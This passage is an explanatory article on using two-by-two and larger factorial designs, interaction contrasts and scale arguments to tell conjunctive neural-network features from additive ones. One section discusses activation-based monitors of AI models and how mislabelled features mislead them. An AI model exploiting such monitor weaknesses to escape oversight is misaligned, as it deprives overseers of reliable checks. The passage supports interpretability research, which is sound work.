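# Factorial experiments for testing whether neural network features compute conjunctions

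## What is a conjunctive feature, and why is it easily confused with a sum?

A factorial experiment varies two or more properties independently and measures the response to every combination. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such experiments to find out whether two influences add up or whether the effect of one depends on the other. The same question applies to artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind language models and image classifiers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what the internal parts of these networks compute, often describe a part as responding to "A and B together", such as a dog in snow or an insult in French. A conjunctive feature is a part that responds when both properties are present, and hardly or not at all when only one is. But a part that adds a signal for A to a signal for B also responds most strongly when both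 are present, so researchers can easily mistake it for a conjunctive feature.

### Neurons, features and their labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that each layer of the network rewrites in turn. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's numbers separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one unit in the middle of an MLP. The unit combines the incoming numbers, passes the result through a nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is well away from its resting value. Many recent models have gated neurons, which multiply two such signals,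 so *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) has to track four combinations of sign.

For years most researchers thought that neurons don't each stand for one describable thing, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a describable property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the network represents as a direction in its activation space, meaning a particular weighted mix of many activation values. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks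 up a little of others.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale network with two layers. Its first layer turns the model's activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative. Its second layer rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

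x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training penalises two things, the error of the reconstruction and the total amount of feature activation, and the second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero on any given token. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Researchers call the learned units "features" too, in the hope that each one matches a describable property. The neutral word for a neuron, a learned feature or any other part whose response one can measure is component.

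Nobody can study 34 million features by hand. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe how most projects label them. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a component most, and give them to another language model, which writes a short description. Templeton and colleagues likewise illustrate their features with examples from the 20 inputs that activate each one most strongly. The label is therefore based entirely on what activates the feature, not on how the feature affects the model's behaviour, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. A good score for such labels is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely changed from their random starting values scored close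 to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Two features that look alike

Suppose that a researcher is studying a model that answers questions from the public, and finds a feature whose strongest examples are all messages in which a child asks about medication. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. The natural label is "child asking about medication". Two quite different features could have earned it:

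| Mean activation | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive feature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Additive feature | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the additive feature, a question about medication raises the activation by 2.0 whoever asks it, and a child's message raises it by 1.9 whatever it is about. Put both on top of the resting value of 0.1 and the result is 4.0, exactly the mean in the last column. Nothing happens when the two properties meet that did not already happen when they were apart. In the conjunctive feature the same arithmetic predicts 0.4, a tenth of the actual response. (The interaction contrast, the standard measure in factorial designs, is the size of that gap.)

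Someone who reads only the strongest examples can't tell the two features apart. Both features average 4.0 on children's questions about medication, so these questions will fill both lists. The features differ in the middle columns, on inputs that have one property but not the other, and the lists leave these inputs out.

Real components respond to different inputs at lower activations than at their highest. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict in general. A vision feature in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) responds weakly to pictures with court-like green surfaces and line markings, and strongly once a tennis ball is in view. This is roughly what one would expect if the feature added evidence for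 a ball to evidence for a court, but also if it were a ball detector that responded slightly to courts. The pictures cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not vary ball and court separately.

Several improvements to the labelling routine help with other errors but not this one. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses neurons that detect cartons but get the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. The method pairs each strongly activating image with the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below its average. This works for the carton neuron, since a cat without a carton leaves it inactive. It would not work for the additive feature. Most messages involve neither children nor medication, so the feature's average is not far above 0.1, and its activation of 2.1 on an adult's question about medication is much too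 high for that message to qualify as a contrast. The labelling model would see messages about children and medication in one set and messages about neither in the other, and would write the same label as before.

Writing new text from the label and checking whether the feature responds also catches some bad labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that the public database Neuronpedia had labeled as web development instructions. Texts written to that description didn't activate the feature, which turned out to concern the programming language Dart. But this check can't distinguish the two invented features, because text written to the description "child asking about medication" has both properties, and both features are equally active on such text.

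Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample the whole range of activations, sorting them into 20 bands and drawing 100 examples across them. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well activating text fits a feature's description, from 0 to 3. Either procedure might turn up an adult asking about ibuprofen, but the result would be hard to interpret. A rater would probably give that message a middling score, which is also what a vague label or a noisy feature would get. And a message from the corpus differs from its neighbours in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in the age of the asker. To fill the middle columns fairly, somebody has to write the messages, changing one property at a time.

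### Sum, AND, OR, or something else

Calling a component a detector of "medication and children" could mean at least four things, and the English word "and" covers all of them.

The feature could be additive, meaning that each property contributes its own amount regardless of the other, or conjunctive, meaning that it computes an AND of the two properties.

The feature could also be an OR, responding to medication and, separately, to children. In the simplest case its four means would be 0.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0, because either property is enough and adding the other has no further effect. Of the possible readings, the usual labelling is most likely to catch this one, because adults with prescriptions and children with homework would both appear among the strongest examples. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts was found in much this way. However, the two responses may add together when both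 properties occur. The means are then those of the additive feature, and "a sum" and "two separate responses" describe the same pattern. Some labelling methods try to write the logic as a formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes an image neuron whose best-fitting formula is (tables OR chairs) AND dining room. Such a formula describes where the neuron fires in an existing set of images, so if the set has few tables outside dining rooms, there is little evidence for the AND.

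The hardest possibility to exclude is the last, that the component responds to some third thing that the two properties together imply. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) suggests that a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about their relationship, such as "fashionable", rather than storing two unrelated concepts for lack of room. In the running example, the third thing might be "a child at risk". Such a feature would be active when a child asks how many tablets to take, and inactive when an adult asks the same question or a child asks about fractions. Its four means could be 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 4.0, identical to those of the conjunctive feature, so the four cells separate it from a sum but not from an AND. Other messages can separate it from an AND. A child home alone who asks how to light the stove should activate a risk feature even though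 the message doesn't involve medication, and a child who asks who discovered aspirin, for a school essay, should not activate it even though both properties are present.

### When a monitor mistakes a sum for an AND

These distinctions matter when people build tools that rely on the labels. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitors that inspect a model's internal activations, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, their automatically generated descriptions and their contributions to the output. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than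 classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Suppose the medication feature is used in that role. Out of 10,000 messages, 500 are from adults asking about medication, 200 are from children asking about other things, and 5 are from children asking about medication. If every message had the mean activation of its cell, an alarm set at 1.5 would go off 5 times with the conjunctive feature, each time correctly, and 705 times with the additive feature. The operator could avoid most of these false alarms by raising the threshold to 3, above the means of both middle cells. But 2.1 is an average, and an adult who lists six drugs with their doses may well push the additive feature past 3. If only one in fifty of the adults' medication questions does so, there are 10 false alarms for 5 true ones.

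Reading the feature as a record of what the model had detected about its user is a worse mistake than a false alarm, because false alarms at least get noticed. Lindsey notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who finds the "child asking about medication" feature at 2.1 may conclude that the model had partly identified the user as a child and gave out a dose anyway. If the feature is additive, any adult's question about medication would produce the same reading. A developer who switches the feature off to protect children would also change the answers that adult patients get.

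### The dispute over reading neurons directly

Researchers also disputed in late 2026 whether individual neurons do one job or several. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour, and that this set is about as small as the equivalent set of sparse autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how many of the weak activations are counted and on what is considered "one thing". Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, found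 that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also gave written descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the comparison passages were random text. Random text seldom mentions medication or a child, so the additive feature could also do well on that test, even with its wrong label.

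In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from the Anthropic Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons promotes the name John both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so a neuron can fire in two unrelated contexts and have the same output in both. In a reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took Goodfire's 2.9% as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These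 figures count the neurons a model needs, regardless of what they mean. None of these measurements is by itself a test for conjunction, because none compares a neuron's response to two properties together with its response to each alone.

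## How does a two-by-two design tell a conjunction from a sum?

The factorial experiment comes from agriculture. In 1926 Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted research station in England, argued against the common advice to change only one thing at a time. A field trial that combines every fertiliser with every seed variety measures the effect of the fertiliser as accurately as a trial of the same size that varies only the fertiliser, and the same is true of the variety. The combined trial also shows whether the effect of the fertiliser depends on the variety. Fisher's analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in the yields among the factors, their combinations and chance. Psychologists adopted both the designs and the analysis. Schad, Vasishth and colleagues (2018), in *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models*, describe ANOVA as a common choice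 for experiments on memory and language.

Testing changes one at a time can miss a large effect of combining them. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF measured how long bearings lasted with and without a new heat treatment and a new outer ring shape, in all four combinations. The relative lifetime was 18 with neither change, 21 with the heat treatment alone and 23 with the new ring alone. Adding the gains of 3 and 5 predicts a lifetime of 26 with both changes, but the measured lifetime was 106.

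### Four cells and one contrast

The simplest factorial design has two factors with two levels each. For the medication feature, the factors are the topic (medication or something else) and the asker (child or adult). A researcher writes each test message, or item, in four versions: "I'm nine. How does ibuprofen work?", the same question from someone aged forty-nine, and both again with "a magnet" in place of "ibuprofen". The researcher then averages the feature's activation over many items, separately for each combination of levels, or cell. The four cell means are m₁₁ when both properties are present, m₁₀ for medication only, m₀₁ for child only and m₀₀ for neither.

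A factor's main effect is the change in response when that factor changes, averaged over the levels of the other factor. For the conjunctive feature, with means of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 4.0, medication raises the activation by 0.2 when an adult asks and by 3.8 when a child asks, so its main effect is 2.0. For the additive feature, with means of 0.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 4.0, medication raises the activation by 2.0 in both cases, so its main effect is also 2.0. The main effect of the asker is 1.9 for both features, so main effects alone can't distinguish them.

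The number that separates them is the interaction contrast (IC):

IC = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

For the conjunctive feature it is 4.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.6, for the additive feature it is 4.0 − 2.1 − 2.0 + 0.1 = 0, and for the bearings it is 80. Regrouped as (m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀), it is the effect of medication when a child asks minus its effect when an adult asks. A positive value means the response is superadditive and a negative value means it is subadditive, the convention that *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* also follows.

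An ideal AND, which responds with 1 when both properties are present and 0 otherwise, has an IC of +1. An OR has an IC of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. An exclusive or (XOR), which responds when exactly one of the properties is present, has an IC of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. These values can change if the researcher measures the response on a different scale.

### An AND also has main effects

ANOVA expresses the same four means as a small equation. Let a be +1 if the message is about medication and −1 if it is not, and let b be +1 for a child and −1 for an adult. Then

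y = μ + αa + βb + γab

where μ is the average of the four means, α and β are half the main effects, and γ belongs to the interaction. Putting in the codes gives m₁₁ = μ + α + β + γ, m₁₀ = μ + α − β − γ, m₀₁ = μ − α + β − γ and m₀₀ = μ − α − β + γ. In the interaction contrast μ, α and β all cancel, and what remains is IC = 4γ.

The equation also shows how much each main effect and the interaction contribute to the variation among the four means. The average squared distance of the means from μ is α² + β² + γ², so the interaction's share is γ² divided by that sum. For an ideal AND, μ, α, β and γ all equal one quarter, so the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the variation.

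| Response | Neither | A only | B only | Both | IC | α | β | γ | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 1/3 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | 1/3 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −½ | 1 |

Searching for large interaction shares can therefore miss conjunctive features. The conjunctive medication feature has an interaction share of only 30%, and a researcher who saw that main effects made up the other 70% of its variation might wrongly call it "mostly additive". Main effects don't rule out an AND, because an AND always produces them. Medication raises this feature's activation on average because half of the medication messages come from children.

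A share above one third is evidence against a simple AND, because it can occur only if adding a property sometimes lowers the response. This happens with XOR, and with a feature that is active when both properties are present and also when neither is. The interaction share also falls quickly when an AND is imperfect. If a feature responds to each property alone at a quarter of its full strength, its IC is still half that of an ideal AND, but its interaction share drops from a third to a ninth.

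The same arithmetic works on a whole activation vector, except that μ, α, β and γ are vectors and their squared lengths replace the squares. Suppose a layer has four units, one for each cell, and each unit has an activation of 1 in its own cell and 0 in the others. Every entry of α, β and γ is then plus or minus 1/4, so all three vectors have the same length and the interaction share is again 1/3. This layer is a lookup table that represents the four kinds of message as unrelated. The share is also 1/3 for any four vectors at equal distances from one another, and it averages 1/3 for four means that differ only by chance. A share of 1/3 is therefore compatible with an AND, an OR, a lookup table or noise.

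### A stricter criterion than a significant interaction

The usual test in an ANOVA is an F test of the interaction, which compares the variation due to the interaction with the variation expected from chance. In a two-by-two design, a significant result is evidence only that the IC differs from zero. The F statistic is a square, so it doesn't distinguish a positive IC from a negative one, and an OR feature with means of 0.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0 would easily give a significant result with its IC of −3.9. A feature with means of 0.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 4.6 would also give one, given enough messages, although it responds at nearly half strength to any adult's question about medication.

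Checking the sign helps, but the IC can be positive even when the response only falls. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, applied the same four-point contrast to the output of a sentiment classifier, replacing words with blanks. For "bad" and "awful" in a hostile film review, the contrast was positive, although each word makes the classifier's output more negative. This happened because the second word lowered the score by less than it would have alone. For example, if either word alone took the score from 0 to −2 and both together took it to −3, the IC would be −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1.

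Psychologists have long made a related mistake. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) describe an imaginary team of clinical researchers who assign male and female therapists to male and female patients and predict that one of the four cells will have the highest outcome, another the second highest, and the remaining two will be equal. The team calls this prediction "the patient-by-therapist interaction" and decides to test it with the interaction F. But the predicted ordering also depends on the main effects, and the interaction F measures only the variation left after ANOVA removes them. For an ideal AND, the test leaves out two thirds of the variation that the hypothesis predicts.

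Under a better criterion, a component shows a conjunctive pattern if (1) its IC is positive, (2) its mean in the "both" cell is above each single-factor mean, and (3) each single-factor mean differs from the baseline, m₀₀, by less than a margin fixed in advance. The second condition rules out the "bad, awful" case. The third is the hardest to meet, and it rules out the additive feature, the OR and the feature with means of 0.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 4.6.

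A planned contrast can test most of this. It is a weighted sum of the cell means. The researcher chooses the weights before seeing the data, and they must add up to zero. For an AND, the weights are −1 for each of the first three cells and 3 for the "both" cell. If the AND is ideal, this contrast accounts for all the variation among the cell means, so its F statistic is three times that of the interaction test on the same data. For the conjunctive medication feature, it accounts for 99.8% of the variation.

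For the additive feature, however, the contrast captures 67% of the variance among the means, because a sum is also highest when both properties are present. With a reasonable number of messages, the contrast would be significant for both features, so the researcher must also examine the variance it leaves unexplained. With these weights, that variance consists entirely of differences among the other three cells. Brauer and McClelland (2005), in *The use of contrasts in data analysis*, accept a predicted pattern only if the contrast explains a significant part of the variance and the remaining variance among the means is non-significant. Abelson and Prentice (1997), in *Contrast Tests of Interaction Hypotheses*, had urged investigators to examine what a contrast leaves unexplained, and Richter (2015) describes the two-part test as current practice among researchers with specific predictions.

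The second condition is the weak point, because a small experiment can meet it by failing to detect a real difference. Schad and colleagues simulate an experiment with five subjects per cell, a standard deviation of 10 and means of 10 for neither factor, 10 for A only, 20 for B only and 40 for both. Factor B alone produces a third of the full rise, yet the data pass the two-part test for the AND pattern: the planned contrast is highly significant (F = 26.7), and the remainder is not (p = 0.22). The confidence interval for the effect of B alone runs from −3 to 23, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one that produces most of the full rise of 30. A non-significant difference does not show that two cells are equal, so the criterion requires equivalence within a margin.

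### What the regression coefficients mean

Most researchers get these numbers from a regression program, and the coefficients depend on how the program codes the levels. The statistical language R uses treatment coding by default, which codes them as 0 and 1. In the simulated data of Schad and colleagues, this gives an interaction coefficient of 20, equal to the IC (40 − 10 − 20 + 10). Sum coding, which uses +1 and −1, gives 5, because the coefficient then estimates γ, a quarter of the IC. The interaction test gives the same result with either coding (t = 2.24, p = 0.04).

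The coefficients of the single factors change more seriously. Under treatment coding, the coefficient of factor A is 0, which is the effect of A when B is absent. Under sum coding, it is significant and has a magnitude of 5, which is half the main effect of A, averaged over both levels of B. Both are correct, but someone comparing two papers could easily think they disagreed, because the "effect of medication" for the conjunctive medication feature would be 0.2 under one coding and 1.0 under the other. Treatment coding is convenient for testing a conjunctive pattern because its two single-factor coefficients are the differences that should be close to zero.

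### When a feature either fires or does not

Some analyses record only whether a component fires. The cell means are then firing rates, p₁₁, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₀₀, and epidemiologists have worked out what such rates imply. They call a set of conditions a sufficient cause if the conditions together guarantee the outcome, and they want to know when the data force one to accept a sufficient cause that contains both factors. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, found a test that doesn't assume that either factor always works in the same direction. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, extended it to any number of factors. For two factors, the condition is

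p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0

Suppose a researcher writes 100 items in four versions each, and the feature fires on 60 of the versions with both properties, 30 with medication only, 25 with a child only and 10 with neither. At most 30 + 25 = 55 items can make the feature fire with one property alone, so at least 5 of the 60 that make it fire with both properties don't make it fire with either one alone.

If both effects are monotonic, meaning that adding a property never stops the feature from firing on any item, the ordinary IC only has to be positive. Suppose that out of 100 items, the feature fires on 65 with both properties, 40 with only the first, 30 with only the second and 10 with neither. The first condition fails, because 65 is less than 40 + 30 = 70. But under monotonicity, the 10 items that fire with neither property also fire with each one alone, so the sum of 70 counts them twice. At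 most 60 items therefore fire when only one property is present, and again at least 5 items need both.

The first example still doesn't prove a pure AND, because the 5 items might be among the 10 that also fire with neither property. To exclude this without assuming monotonicity, VanderWeele and Richardson subtract p₀₀ as well. Here that gives 60 − 30 − 25 − 10 = −5, which is below zero, so the test can't rule it out. Geneticists look for the same pure AND pattern between genes and call it compositional epistasis.

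In medicine these inequalities are necessary because nobody can observe the same patient both as a smoker and as a lifelong non-smoker. With a network, the researcher can run all four versions of an item through the model, count the items with the AND pattern directly, and check monotonicity instead of assuming it. The inequalities are still useful when different texts fill the four cells, as with messages from an existing collection. Either way, a positive result shows that some items need both properties, not that most do. The result also depends on the firing threshold. With a threshold of 3, even the additive feature's four means look like a perfect AND.

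### Three factors and more

Suppose that the researcher now suspects that the medication feature also requires the child to be alone. The design has eight cells, and the highest-order contrast measures how far the interaction between two of the factors changes with the third:

m₁₁₁ − (m₁₁₀ + m₁₀₁ + m₀₁₁) + (m₁₀₀ + m₀₁₀ + m₀₀₁) − m₀₀₀

For an ideal three-way AND this is +1, but it is also +1 for a three-way OR (1 − 3 + 3 − 0), so the sign no longer distinguishes the two. VanderWeele and Richardson show that a positive three-way coefficient is not enough to establish a three-way conjunction of causes, even if all the effects are monotonic. With monotonic effects and 0/1 coding, it must also be larger than at least one of the three single-factor coefficients. The OR fails this test because all four coefficients are 1. The interaction share is even less useful than before, because an ideal three-way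 AND spreads its variation equally over seven effects, so only a seventh goes to the three-way interaction.

VanderWeele and Richardson's example is a study of bladder cancer with 215 patients and 191 controls. Compared with people who had none of the three factors, smokers with both of two genetic variants had 6.3 times the odds of cancer, and every other group had between 1.1 and 3.4 times the odds. These odds suggest a three-way conjunction, but the test for one was inconclusive. Assuming monotonicity, the difference between the three-way coefficient and the one for smoking was 1.21, with a confidence interval from −3.83 to 6.26. Without that assumption, the estimate was negative, and a positive one was needed to show a conjunction. The sample was small for this test, which divides about 400 people among eight groups and depends on a difference between differences.

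A two-by-two design can miss a conjunction if a third factor is held at the wrong level. For example, if the feature requires the child to be alone and all the test messages mention a parent, the IC will be zero. Tsang and colleagues built artificial functions that included ANDs of 20 inputs and tested whether different methods could find the interacting pairs. Two-way ANOVA scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Their own method, which computes the contrast for each pair once with the other inputs present and once with them all blank, scored 1.0.

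With any number of factors the pattern of signs is the same: add the cell with every property present, subtract the cells with one missing, add those with two missing, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi used this alternating sum in game theory in 1963, and it is now known as the Harsanyi dividend. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, use it to explain the outputs of neural networks. For a set S of words in one input, the dividend is

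I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the network's output when, of the words in S, only those in T remain and everything else in the input is masked. |S| and |T| are the numbers of words. For two words this is exactly the interaction contrast. In "It is raining cats and dogs", the dividend of the last four words would measure an effect on the output that disappears if any one of them is missing.

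Chen and colleagues call a non-zero dividend an AND interaction, but it doesn't always indicate an AND. As they point out, "x or y" equals x + y minus "x and y", so an OR also produces a non-zero dividend, with a negative sign. They therefore divide the output into one part for ANDs and another for ORs, but there are many ways to do so. When they searched for the simplest division twice, using the same sentence and language model but different starting values, the two sets of strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. To address this, they prefer interactions shared by several networks trained for the same task. Masking is also less flexible than rewriting, because a feature such as "the asker is a child" is often not a word that one can delete.

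The number of cells doubles with each added factor. Ten factors need 1,024 cells, or 51,200 messages at 50 items per cell. Experimenters in other fields often save effort by running only a fraction of the cells, but then some effects become impossible to tell apart. For example, with half of the cells in the three-factor medication design, the interaction between medication and child can't be separated from the main effect of being alone, which makes the smaller design a poor choice for testing that interaction.

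Another way to reduce the work is to ignore interactions among three or more variables. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fits an ANOVA model to a trained network's predictions. It sorts each input variable into bins, estimates a table of main effects for every variable and a table of interactions for every pair, and shifts the entries of each interaction table so that its rows and columns sum to zero. The root mean square of an interaction table then measures the strength of that interaction. On artificial problems and tabular data, this method found the true interactions more accurately than sampling methods based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. It worked less well on image and text inputs, where the variables were coordinates of another model's internal representation and had no obvious levels to cross.

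## Does the answer depend on the scale of measurement?

An interaction contrast compares differences, so its value depends on which differences count as equal. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Increasing speed by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes when the driver goes from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when the driver goes from 60 to 70 km/h. Whether the two changes are equal depends on whether they are measured in kilometres per hour or in minutes, and neither unit is wrong. The same problem arises with activations, logits and probabilities, because each is a nonlinear function of another quantity in the network.

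### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised the problem for memory research. In a hypothetical experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, and recall drops further in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't establish that forgetting is faster in that condition, because psychologists use recall rates as a sign of something else, such as the quality of the stored information, and they rarely know the curve that relates the two. Loftus drew four possible rising curves. Under two of them, quality also fell faster in the condition where recall dropped further. Under another it fell equally fast in both conditions, and under the last it fell faster in the other condition.

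An interaction is removable if some order-preserving rescaling of the response makes the effects add. The standard example is a product, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | IC | IC after log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Conjunctive pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
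| Crossover | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 18 | 6 |

The numbers for the product come from *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014). Each property multiplies the response by four, so each adds 2 on the base-2 log scale. Additivity can also disappear when the scale changes, just as an interaction can. The sum is additive on the original scale but has a negative interaction on the log scale. In a crossover, the effect of one property changes direction depending on the other.

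Most published interactions do not cross. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant two-by-two interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found that only four crossed. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned that a change of scale can remove an interaction.

### Why a conjunctive pattern is harder to remove

Let g be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. After rescaling every cell with g, the interaction contrast is

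IC = [g(m₁₁) − g(m₀₁)] − [g(m₁₀) − g(m₀₀)]

A strictly increasing g can change the size of each bracket but not its sign. In the crossover above, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so the IC is positive for every such g. For the conjunctive pattern, let c be the value in the three equal cells and d the value in the "both" cell, with d > c. The first bracket is g(d) − g(c), which is positive, and the second is g(c) − g(c) = 0. So no strictly increasing rescaling can make the effects additive.

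This protection depends on exact equality. Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that rescaling can remove an interaction if it is smaller than the smaller main effect, but not if it is larger. An ideal AND is on the boundary because α, β and γ are all equal, a case Wagenmakers and colleagues call "borderline nonremovable". The conjunctive medication feature, with means of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 4.0, is just within the removable range, because γ is 0.9 and β is 0.95. Its interaction is removable in principle, but only on a scale where the rise from 0.3 to 4.0 equals the rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Taking logarithms to base 2 still leaves an IC of 2.7.

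The proof applies to four individual numbers and may not hold for averages over many messages, because transforming the activations can change how their means compare. For example, two messages with activations of 0 and 2 have the same mean as two with activations of 1 and 1, but squaring the activations makes the means 2 and 1. Checking for the pattern within each item avoids this problem.

Designs with more levels can rule out additivity even when no lines cross. Suppose the topic is no drug, a drug or a dose, and the asker is an adult, a teenager or a child. Suppose also that (teenager, dose) exceeds (child, drug) and that (adult, drug) exceeds (teenager, no drug). If the scale is additive, adding the two inequalities cancels "teenager" and "drug", so (adult, dose) must exceed (child, no drug). Measurement theorists call this rule double cancellation. Loftus gives numbers that break it,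 with 0.70 above 0.65 and 0.45 above 0.35 but 0.50 below 0.55, so no increasing rescaling can make them additive.

### A floor can create the pattern

Loftus assumed a strictly increasing function and set floors and ceilings aside. Neural networks have floors by design. A simple neuron first computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then outputs the pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its output is flat for negative pre-activations.

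Suppose that medication and a child each contribute 2 to a neuron's pre-activation, and that the bias is −2.5:

| | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| ReLU output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GELU output | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 1.40 | 1.7 |

The pre-activation is perfectly additive, but the ReLU output is a conjunctive pattern that would meet every condition of the strict criterion. The proof still holds for the outputs, since no strictly increasing rescaling of 0, 0, 0 and 1.5 makes them additive. But the ReLU maps both −2.5 and −0.5 to 0, so we can't use the proof to infer anything about the pre-activation. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn psychologists about a similar problem, in which a task is so hard that everyone performs at chance and real differences between conditions become almost impossible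 to detect.

A crossover can also appear when the inputs merely add. Many language models replace the ReLU with a smooth relative called the GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. The GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, so a larger pre-activation can produce a smaller output. In the table, each property alone lowers the GELU output and both together raise it, which is technically a crossover.

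However, a ReLU can distort a sum in only one direction. Loftus notes that if the connecting curve only gets steeper, the uninterpretable interactions are those that grow towards higher responses. A ReLU is such a curve apart from its flat part. If both properties raise the pre-activation additively, the output can be superadditive but never subadditive. So if a ReLU neuron has an OR pattern, in which neither property lowers the output and the IC is negative, its pre-activation must be non-additive.

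An interpretability researcher can read the pre-activation directly and see how close the single-property cells came to the threshold, whereas psychologists usually have to guess the values that a floor effect hides. Here each property alone contributes 2.0 of the 2.5 units needed to reach the threshold.

### Is a thresholded sum a conjunction?

The neuron in the table isn't a trick case. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the fact that for inputs of 0 or 1,

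x₁ AND x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

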